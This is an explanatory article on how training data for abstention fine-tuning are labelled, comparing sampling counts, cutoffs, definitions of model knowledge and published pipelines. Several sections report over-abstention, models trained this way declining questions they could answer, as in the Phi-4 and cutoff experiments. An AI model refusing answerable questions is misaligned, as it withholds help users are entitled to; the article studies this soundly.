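# Estimating What a Language Model Knows When Building Honesty Training Labels

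## How "I don't know" training data are made

Abstention fine-tuning trains a language model further to abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or an equivalent, when it cannot answer a question, and to go on answering the rest. It is a response to hallucination, the tendency of such models to produce false statements as fluently as true ones. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, on questions with their answers, that gave New York as the birthplace of Blaine Willenborg. The correct answer is Miami, and abstaining would have served the user better than a wrong answer.

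The training data pair each question with a target reply for the model to learn. The target is a correct answer if the model knows the answer and "I don't know" if it does not, so somebody first has to sort the questions. People can judge whether a reply is harmful, but whether a model knows a piece of trivia depends on the model, and nobody has a list of what it has retained. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out in *Alignment for Honesty* that even the full training data would not supply such a list, because models do not memorise everything in those data and sometimes fail to use what they did memorise. They and many later researchers therefore estimate knowledge from behaviour, by asking the model each question several times, counting the correct answers and applying a cutoff. The quality of the training set then depends on how well that count measures knowledge.

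Training a model on the right answer to every question, without first sorting out the ones it doesn't know, can make it less accurate on questions it could already answer. Yang and colleagues trained a model this way on 8,000 trivia questions, then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that it had written and answered correctly before training. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%, while a version trained to abstain on unknown questions scored 95.9%. The researchers suspect that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

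### From one question to one label

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number *T* is the temperature. Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so ten samples can yield ten different answers to the same question. At *T* = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and a lower temperature shifts it towards the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding, which papers often write as temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so it yields only one answer per question.

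A grader, which is either a rule or a second model, then decides whether each sampled answer matches the gold answer, the reference answer that a trivia dataset supplies for each question. Most of this research uses TriviaQA, which has 87,622 training questions. A gold answer can be doubtful. For example, TriviaQA gives "True" as the answer to whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, but Yang and colleagues find no conclusive evidence for this. The simplest grader searches the reply for the gold answer as a string of characters. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* and cite an agreement of about 90% with human judges on TriviaQA. For longer replies, Yang and colleagues also have ChatGPT extract the short answer and rate its consistency with the gold answer from 0 to 1.

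One of their questions can serve to walk through the steps. It asks which conductor married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*, and the gold answer is Daniel Barenboim. Under greedy decoding their model, an open chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, named Sir John Gielgud and gave him Elizabeth Taylor as a wife. At temperature 1 it named Simon Rattle, then Neville Marriner, then Colin Davis, this time with Jacqueline du Pré as the wife. (Du Pré is the Jackie of the film, and her husband was Barenboim.)

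The paper prints three samples, all wrong. If this were a training question and seven more samples were also wrong, the share of correct answers would be 0 out of 10. That is below this pipeline's cutoff of 0.1, so the question would be labeled "unknown" and its target would be "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." If one of the ten samples had named Barenboim, the share would have reached 0.1, the question would have been labeled "known", and that correct reply would have become the target.

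Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters over thousands of such pairs so that each target becomes more probable after its question. The calculation uses only the text of the target, not how often the model answered correctly. A question the model got right ten times out of ten and one it got right only once therefore both have a plain correct answer as their target.

### What the count estimates, and how a label goes wrong

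Behind the count stands a quantity that nobody observes directly. The success probability, *p*, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given question is correct, for a fixed model, prompt and sampling setting. The trial count, *m*, is the number of answers sampled per question. If the grader passes *k* of them, the sampled accuracy is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{m}$$

and it serves as an estimate of *p*. The cutoff, τ, is the sampled accuracy at or above which a question counts as known:

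$$\text{label} = \begin{cases}\text{known} & \text{if } \hat{p} \ge \tau\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value of *p* depends on the setting as well as the model, so changing the prompt or temperature changes it even though the model's knowledge stays the same. The pipeline can only estimate *p* from a few sampled answers, and the estimate can be too high or too low by chance, especially when *m* is small.

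A false "known" label marks a question as known when the model, by the stated definition of knowing, does not know the answer. In the conductor question, for example, a model that keeps guessing famous conductors will eventually name Barenboim, and with a cutoff of one in ten, one such guess is enough for the question to be labelled known. Training then presents a lucky guess as the right behaviour, which is a milder form of the fault in the shortcut above.

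A false "unknown" label marks a question as unknown although the model knows the answer. For example, if the model always answers "Barenboim" but the grader accepts only the string "Daniel Barenboim", the sampled accuracy will be 0 and the training target will be an apology for not knowing. Such labels push the model towards over-abstention, which means declining to answer questions it could have answered correctly.

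Both errors depend on how "knowing" is defined. If it means "at least one correct answer in these ten samples", only a grading mistake can make the label wrong, but we then learn very little about the model from the label.

### How published pipelines label

Zhang and colleagues sample the least, taking only one prediction per question. If the prediction matches the gold answer, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set. For open questions, the grader checks whether the first few tokens contain the gold answer. The main R-Tuning method keeps the gold answer as the target for every question and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure", although accounts of it often present it as training a model to refuse. At test time, the model answers first and then completes a statement about its certainty.

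Only a variant, R-Tuning-R, fits the definition of abstention fine-tuning. It replaces each answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown." On factual questions from the same domains as its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44% and got 86% of those right. The original model scored 72% on the same subset and 38% on the whole test set. So the trained model answered questions that the original model was already good at, and training also raised accuracy on them.

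Another variant, R-Tuning-U, does without gold answers when it sorts. It samples ten answers at temperature 0.7 and computes their entropy, a measure of how much they scatter:

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

Here *p*(*a*<sub>*j*</sub> | *q*) is the share of the ten answers that were *a*<sub>*j*</sub>. The half of the questions with the highest entropy are labeled "I am unsure". Entropy measures consistency, so if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the question is classed as certain.

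Most pipelines that count correct answers take ten samples, but they differ in how many must be correct. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, require at least one. With ten samples, this is equivalent to Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, but the labels may differ because Xue and colleagues sample at temperature 0.2 and put a different worked example before the question each time. Cheng and colleagues require all ten to be correct. They chose this cutoff for simplicity and found that lowering it makes the model more helpful but less cautious.

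Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, use their labels to score models on a benchmark, not to train them. They count a question as known if the model's greedy answer is correct. If that answer is wrong or the model refuses, they sample 20 more answers at temperature 0.7 and count the question as known if more than a quarter (at least six) are correct.

Repeated sampling predates all of these. In 2022, researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from 30 sampled answers per question at temperature 1. They made each answer a separate data point, marked right or wrong, and applied no cutoff, so the training data preserved the proportion of correct answers.

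| Pipeline | Answers per question (*m*) | When the question counts as known | Target if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The prediction matches the gold answer | Gold answer plus "I am unsure"; in R-Tuning-R, a phrase of uncertainty alone |
| Yang and colleagues | 10, temperature 1 | τ = 0.1 (at least 1 of 10) | A fixed apology |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | τ = 1.0 (all 10) | A fixed refusal |
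| Xue and colleagues | 10, temperature 0.2, ten different prompts | At least 1 of 10, equal to τ = 0.1 | "Sorry, I don't know." |
| Chern and colleagues | 1 greedy; if that fails, 20 at temperature 0.7 | Greedy answer correct, or more than 0.25 of the 20 | None (test labels) |
| P(IK) training, 2022 | 30, temperature 1 | No cutoff in training | None (the model learns to predict a probability) |

The choice of rule changes the labels for a good part of a dataset. Yang and colleagues chose their questions so that greedy decoding got half of them right, but they say the model "can hardly be expected to know" around 25% of them. If that figure reflects the labels at τ = 0.1, about half of the greedy failures were labelled known once the model had ten tries. Cheng and colleagues applied the all-ten rule to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family and labelled 55% of their TriviaQA test questions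 unknown.

The pipelines also differ in which answer they train the model to give to known questions. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues use one of the model's own correct replies, whereas Xue and colleagues keep the dataset's gold answer. Training on the model's own reply adds no new wording and, if the label is right, no new fact.

More recent papers still use TriviaQA. *GRAIT* (2025) queries the model on TriviaQA with a prompt that contains three solved questions. The prompt doesn't offer the option to abstain, so the model has to attempt an answer. But its training prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, tells the model to reply "I don't know" when it does not know. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds its training data from the 87,622 TriviaQA questions and tests models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. It reports unnecessary and appropriate abstentions separately.

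### What developers disclose

Companies that build large models say much less about their labels than academic groups do. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it reduced hallucination using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT, and reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on an internal test of general factual claims. In describing that training, OpenAI doesn't mention sorting questions into known and unknown.

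Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a procedure that sorts questions by how the model answers them. The developers take a snippet of the pre-training data, have Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and sample replies from the model. Llama 3 then grades the replies for correctness, using the snippet as the gold answer, and for informativeness. If the replies are consistently informative and incorrect, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes training data. Every question therefore concerns something in the model's training text, which is not true of a trivia dataset. The section on factuality doesn't give the number of samples, the temperature or a numerical meaning for "consistently", so it is unclear what happens to a question that the model gets right one time in five.

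Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) comes closest to the academic recipe. The developers ran the model multiple times on trivia questions, including those in TriviaQA. They used the correct answer as the training target for questions the model usually got right and a refusal for those it usually got wrong. They also added pairs of replies that train the model to prefer one over the other. The report again gives no numbers for "multiple" or "usually". As this training progressed, the model left more and more questions unattempted on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that it very rarely gets right. Its SimpleQA score ended below the base model's, and Microsoft defends the result as better behaviour.

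The three reports confirm that at least two large developers have trained on labels of this kind. They omit the values of *m* and τ, so outsiders cannot estimate how many of those labels were wrong. The reports also date from 2023 and 2024, so they are not evidence of how developers label data for 2026 models.

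## What it means for a model to know an answer

Researchers who sort questions into known and unknown rarely say what they mean by "know." The word has at least four senses, and a model can know an answer in one sense but not another.

*Reliable production* means that the model gives the correct answer nearly every time it is asked the question. Sampled accuracy estimates this directly. *Ranking* means that some score computed from the model puts the correct answer above the wrong ones, even if the model seldom or never produces it, much as people can pick out a name from a list when they cannot recall it. *Encoding* means that the model's parameters hold the fact, so some prompt will elicit it, though the plain question may not. *Stable belief* means that the model gives the same answer across samples and wordings, whether or not that answer is true. A false belief is not knowledge, but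 it matters here because honesty concerns what a speaker believes. "Belief" here refers only to this stability, whether or not models have minds.

### From sampled accuracy to knowledge

Labelling by sampled accuracy assumes that a model knows the answer when its sampled accuracy is high and does not know it when its sampled accuracy is low. Both assumptions are true almost by definition if knowing an answer means producing it reliably. Under the other definitions, they are claims about how models work and can be false.

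Lucky guesses are a problem for the premise about high accuracy, at least when the cutoff is low. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models. The samples contained at least one correct answer for about 44% of the questions, but the models' greedy answers were correct for only 21%, and an answer picked at random from the samples was correct 13% of the time. The best method they had for choosing among the 1,000 answers reached only 24%. They suggest that the correct answers this method missed may have been guesses. Raising the cutoff removes most such guesses, except on questions with few possible answers, where guessing alone can score well.

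A consistent false belief is harder to classify. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state, when the capital is Olympia. If the model does so in all ten samples, its sampled accuracy is 0 and the pipeline labels the question "unknown". This is partly right, because the model does not give the true answer. But the target reply, "I don't know", suits a model that has no answer, and this one has a firm but wrong answer.

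Yang and colleagues set such cases aside. They hypothesise that when a commonly used model gets a general trivia question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes between reading its input and choosing a token, for two kinds of hallucination. The hidden states of one kind form their own clusters, so it is easy to detect. Those of the other kind largely overlap with the hidden states behind factual answers, and standard detection methods miss it. This overlap is what one would expect if models retrieve some false answers in the same way as true ones, though it doesn't prove that the model holds a false belief.

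### Ranking the right answer first without producing it

The premise about low accuracy faces its hardest test in answers that a model never produces but still ranks first. To look for them, Gekhman and colleagues needed a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on production. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, and *W* the set of plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as other companies. A scoring function *S* uses the model to give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one:

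$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging *K*<sub>*q*</sub> over all the ways of phrasing the question gives *K*. If *K* = 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and the model has full knowledge of the fact.

The value of *K* depends on the scoring function, which can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The researchers tried three external scores. Two measure how likely the model is to produce the answer, with and without an adjustment for its length. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether a candidate answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True". An internal score can also use hidden states. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier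 that predicts from hidden states whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external score.

They applied this to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The candidates for each question were one greedy answer, 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and the gold answer if the model had not produced it. A language model judged which candidates were correct.

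One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01. There were six candidates, two correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma was more likely to produce the correct answer than the wrong one in three pairs, so *K*<sub>*q*</sub> was 0.375 by this measure. P(True) ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The gold answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. A pipeline that drew ten answers would usually have drawn no correct ones and labelled the question "unknown".

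The probe measured more knowledge than the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. For 7.2%, no correct answer appeared in any wording and the gold answer had a probability below 0.01, yet *K* was 1. These questions would all be labeled "unknown", which is wrong by the ranking definition, and no practical number of samples would correct the label.

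The 7.2% figure is rough because the researchers used only one phrasing of each question, and a single mistake by the judge can make full knowledge look like partial knowledge or the reverse. A correct answer can also rank first by luck, which is more likely when the model has produced only a few different wrong answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise a more basic objection, arguing that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already visible in the model's output scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model always answered "yes", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and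 "no" did so 89% of the time. The "yes" score was always higher, even for invalid conclusions, and shifting the cutoff between the two answers by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* compares rankings and uses no threshold. The logic task also puts all the premises in the prompt, so the model has no fact to recall. Another of Villuri and colleagues' results is more relevant to the *Inside-Out* gap. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, ten surface features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In the never-produced cases, the gold answer comes from a dataset and the wrong candidates come from the model, so a probe could be responding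 partly to how the answers look.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues report in *Masked by Consensus* that, on standard evaluations, probes on other models' hidden states predict a model's correctness about as well as probes on its own. The probes may be detecting which questions models in general get right. This objection applies less to ranking candidate answers to the same question, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them. I therefore think models probably have hidden knowledge of some facts, but how much is still uncertain.

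Tao and colleagues find a larger gap using a simpler measure. They check whether the correct answer appears among the model's most probable next tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the top token matched the answer in 17.2% of cases, and at least one of the top five matched in 57.9%. But a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so an unknown number of these matches are coincidental.

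### Facts a model encodes but does not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define both encoding and knowledge by the model's behaviour, without using hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

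To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and had it continue. In a second version, a question about the bassist replaced the unfinished sentence. To test knowledge, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different wordings, and two reversed the direction and asked for the band. They sampled eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and computed *g*(*q*), the share of gradable answers that were correct. With *E* as the set of encoding tasks for a fact and *Q* as the set of four questions, the definitions are:

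$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q$$

One success is enough to show that the model encodes a fact, but the model must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. The researchers ran the four questions with and without "thinking", the text a model writes to reason before it answers. They ran the encoding tasks only without thinking, so that a model could not pass by working out the answer.

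Each fact has a profile based on the results. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models. It omits facts that a model did not encode and answered only with thinking, which make up under 1% of the facts for these models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
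| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |

Low accuracy is therefore better evidence that a fact is missing from a small model than from a large one. Nearly two-thirds of the facts that Gemma 3 4B did not recall directly were not encoded, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5. Most research on abstention labels uses small open models, where "unknown" more often means that the fact is missing. On a larger model, the same procedure would mostly pick out facts that the model encodes but fails to recall.

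Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since passing one of two tests is easier than passing four of four. A labelling pipeline that uses only one question per fact would label more of these facts "known" than the table suggests. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so encoding rates may be lower for other material.

The reversed questions show how a single fact can receive two labels. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 knew 82.9% when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran the other way. When Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from, the reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce. These results count against a common earlier interpretation of the drop on reversed questions, known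 as the reversal curse, which was that models learn a link in one direction only. A pipeline might thus label "Who was the bassist?" known and "Which band did he form?" unknown. Both labels could be correct for their own questions without settling whether the model knows the fact.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it encoded. For the most-visited fifth, it encoded 99.5% of facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those.

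### What reasoning before answering changes

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not recall directly, and under 20% of those it did not encode. The difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts and less often lets it infer new ones. Thinking also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine percentage points to two.

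Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect of reasoning in models that let users switch it on or off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so any gain must come from better use of what they already store. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain is surprising because most of the questions can be answered with a single fact, without a chain of deduction.

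One of the two causes they found is extra computation, regardless of the text's content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected 1,000-question subset of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length itself mattered, but adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

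The other cause is that recalling related facts helps the model reach the one it needs. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer from this list and supplied the rest as context, with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they supplied meaningless filler of similar length instead.

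A model can also invent facts as it reasons toward an answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Part of this gap might exist because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning texts for the same question.

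Asking a model to reason does not always make it more reliable. When Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters to reason step by step, the models were more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to do so consistently. The same change of prompt could therefore add "known" labels at a low cutoff and remove them at a high one. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and another question set, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They conclude that the models do not reason in the best way for recall by default, and that further training can improve their reasoning.

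### A label for one prompt and one reasoning budget

The success probability *p* therefore depends partly on the reasoning budget, meaning how much text the model may write before it answers. If developers make the labels with reasoning off and then deploy the model with reasoning on, the model will be able to answer some of the questions labeled "unknown", but training will have taught it to abstain on them.

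The prompt matters in the same way, and inviting a model to abstain can lower the number of questions it answers correctly. Tao and colleagues allowed models to answer "unsure" and then blocked the tokens for that reply. Blocking them raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 11.2% to 23.0% on questions about the most common DBpedia entities. A pipeline that offered the option while measuring knowledge would have labelled as "unknown" many questions that the model answered correctly once it was removed. A label should therefore come with the prompt, sampling setting and reasoning budget used to produce it, because it doesn't show what the model knows under different ones.

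Yang and colleagues take a practical approach to this problem by shifting their focus "from 'knowledge' to 'questions'". They decide whether a model should abstain based on whether it can give the correct answer. This works well for abstention. A user who asks Gemma about the Volvo B58 will most likely get the answer "BMW", and a probe that ranks "Volvo Buses" first doesn't help that user. "I don't know" would be a better response, so the "unknown" label is appropriate even if the model's hidden states contain the answer.

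However, the reply doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, which limits what developers should conclude from the label. If the model would answer correctly with a longer reasoning budget, allowing one may be better than training it to abstain. The reply also doesn't justify describing the labels as a map of the model's knowledge. Yang and colleagues call their own approximation of the boundary of a model's knowledge "far from perfect".

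### Honesty and truthfulness

A speaker is honest if they say what they believe, and truthful if they say what is true. Someone who believes Seattle is the capital of Washington state and says so is honest but not truthful. Yang and colleagues draw this distinction and say that their aim is honesty. But they derive their labels by comparing the model's answers with gold answers, and no step in the pipeline measures what the model believes.

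Where the model reliably gives the true answer, this makes no difference, because the honest reply and the truthful one are the same. But if the model has a stable false belief, the honest reply is to state it, while the label trains the model to say "I don't know". If the model has no stable answer and guesses correctly once in ten tries, the honest reply is "I don't know", but a cutoff of 0.1 trains it to state the guess as fact. The gold answer determines the target in both cases, so the labels train the model to be truthful, and to abstain where it usually fails to be. They train honesty only to the extent that wrong answers are inventions rather than beliefs, as Yang and colleagues hypothesize.

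One can defend "I don't know" as an honest reply even when the model holds a false belief, by reading it as "I cannot answer this correctly", which is a true and useful statement about the model's ability. But it does not report what the model believes, since a model that answers Seattle every time it is asked for the capital of Washington state shows no sign of doubt. Labels based on consistency, like those of R-Tuning-U, come closer to honesty in the strict sense because they ignore the gold answer when sorting questions. However, they would mark the Washington question "I am sure", which is of little help to somebody who wants to know the capital.

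## Where to put the cutoff between known and unknown

Once a pipeline has counted a model's correct answers, developers must choose the cutoff that turns the count into a label. Published cutoffs range from 0.1 to 1.0, and better measurement alone cannot show which is right. Even if a developer knew that a model answers a question correctly exactly half the time, whether the model should answer it would still depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one.

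### The cost that each cutoff implies

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so that λ (lambda) is the cost of an error relative to the value of a correct answer. If the success probability is *p*, the expected score from answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

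Read in the other direction, a cutoff τ suits a developer for whom λ = τ/(1 − τ).

| Cutoff τ | Implied λ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | One correct answer makes up for nine wrong ones |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | One correct answer makes up for three wrong ones |
| 0.5 | 1 | One correct answer makes up for one wrong one |
| 0.9 | 9 | It takes nine correct answers to make up for a wrong one |
| 1.0 | No finite value | No number of correct answers makes up for a wrong one |

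In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to tests. They propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Here *t* corresponds to τ and the penalty to λ. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the case *t* = 0, where mistakes lose no points, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

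Nobody can look up the correct λ, because ideally it would reflect the real-world harm of errors, which varies with the question, the application and the users. An error in a pub quiz does much less harm than an error about a drug dose.

The rule assumes that *p* is the chance of a correct answer in actual use. Labelling pipelines mostly estimate it from randomly sampled answers, but a deployed model may decode greedily. In *Inside-Out*, greedy answers were right more often than randomly chosen samples. If that gap is typical, a cutoff on sampled accuracy is somewhat stricter than it looks for a model that decodes greedily.

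### Two labels for the same question

Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both draw ten samples, but the first group requires one correct answer and the second requires ten. For a question with *p* = 0.5, the chances of a "known" label are

$$\text{at least one of ten: } 1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999 \qquad\qquad \text{all ten: } 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

The two rules would therefore almost always label this question differently, even when applied to the same ten answers. One label trains the model to answer and the other trains it to abstain. Either can be right, because the expected score from answering is +0.44 if λ is 1/9 and −4 if λ is 9.

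The all-ten rule is less absolute than τ = 1.0 suggests. With ten samples, the sampled accuracy moves in steps of 0.1, so every cutoff above 0.9 requires ten correct answers, and the rule suits any λ above 9. In the same way, the one-in-ten rule suits any λ up to 1/9. (Near either cutoff, the luck of the draw can also decide the label.)

Neither group bases its cutoff on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, and the low cutoff fits poorly with its stated purpose. Yang and colleagues want users to be able to trust a model's answers without checking them elsewhere, but τ = 0.1 means accepting nine wrong answers to get one correct answer. They recommend a higher cutoff where users care most about trustworthiness.

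### What happened when researchers moved the cutoff

Yang and colleagues tracked two scores as they raised the cutoff τ. The prudence score is how often the trained model abstains on questions that neither it nor the original model answered correctly. The over-conservativeness score is how often it abstains on questions the original model answered correctly. At τ = 0.1, prudence was 47.7% and over-conservativeness was 9.9%. Both rose with the cutoff, so the trained model made fewer errors but also withheld more correct answers. The paper plots the scores for higher cutoffs but doesn't give the exact values.

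Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labels made with different cutoffs. As the cutoff rose, the model gave fewer correct answers and abstained on more of the questions labelled unknown. Their main measure, the truthful rate, also rose. It is the share of all questions that the model either answered correctly or abstained on when they were labelled unknown.

The reported figures are for cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 in models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The rows differ in how much weight the training also gave to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reply.

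| Weight of ordinary fine-tuning | Truthful rate at τ = 0.5 (%) | Truthful rate at τ = 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.28 | 66.14 |
| 0.01 | 72.39 | 77.89 |
| 0.1 | 72.06 | 76.68 |
| 0.5 | 72.31 | 75.55 |
| 1.0 | 72.08 | 75.72 |

The first row shows the opposite result because the model trained at τ = 1.0 sometimes garbled the standard refusal, and the evaluation detects abstentions by their wording. If we compare the best result at each cutoff, the strict cutoff leads by 3.6 points.

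This lead is weak evidence for a strict cutoff because the measure is biased toward one. Abstaining earns full credit on any question labelled unknown, and at τ = 1.0 that includes a question the model answers correctly nine times in ten. Raising the cutoff therefore increases the number of questions on which abstaining earns credit. Keeping the test labels fixed at τ = 1.0 would not solve the problem, since a model trained with the strict cutoff would then be tested with the same cutoff.

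The results look worse when scored with λ, and they show that a strict cutoff in the labels did not produce an equally strict model. After plain fine-tuning at τ = 1.0, the model answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. It abstained on about 43% of the questions labelled known, which the original model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. These abstentions made up 19.2% of the whole test set. The model's total score is positive only if λ is below about 4.8, so someone with a λ above 9, for whom the all-ten rule is the right one, would have done better with a model that always abstains.

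### Four grades in place of two labels

A single cutoff treats all questions on one side of it alike. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) instead sort questions into four grades, using a scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each type of question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples. They then took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 for every question and prompt, a total of 170 answers per question. The grade depends first on the greedy answers, because they expect a model that knows an answer to give it consistently.

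| Grade | Greedy answers correct (of 10) | Sampled answers correct (of 160) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | Any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | At least 1 | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions built from the database Wikidata. The capital of Toledo District in Belize is MaybeKnown because the greedy answer was correct (Punta Gorda) with some prompts and wrong (Belmopan) with others. Scott McGrew's occupation is WeaklyKnown because the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the samples, while the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor". The model had 160 tries at naming an occupation, so some successes of this kind are probably guesses.

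Under these grades, the share of questions counted as known is 24% if only HighlyKnown questions count and 64% if a single correct answer out of 170 is enough. The choice of cutoff can therefore change the label for 40% of the questions.

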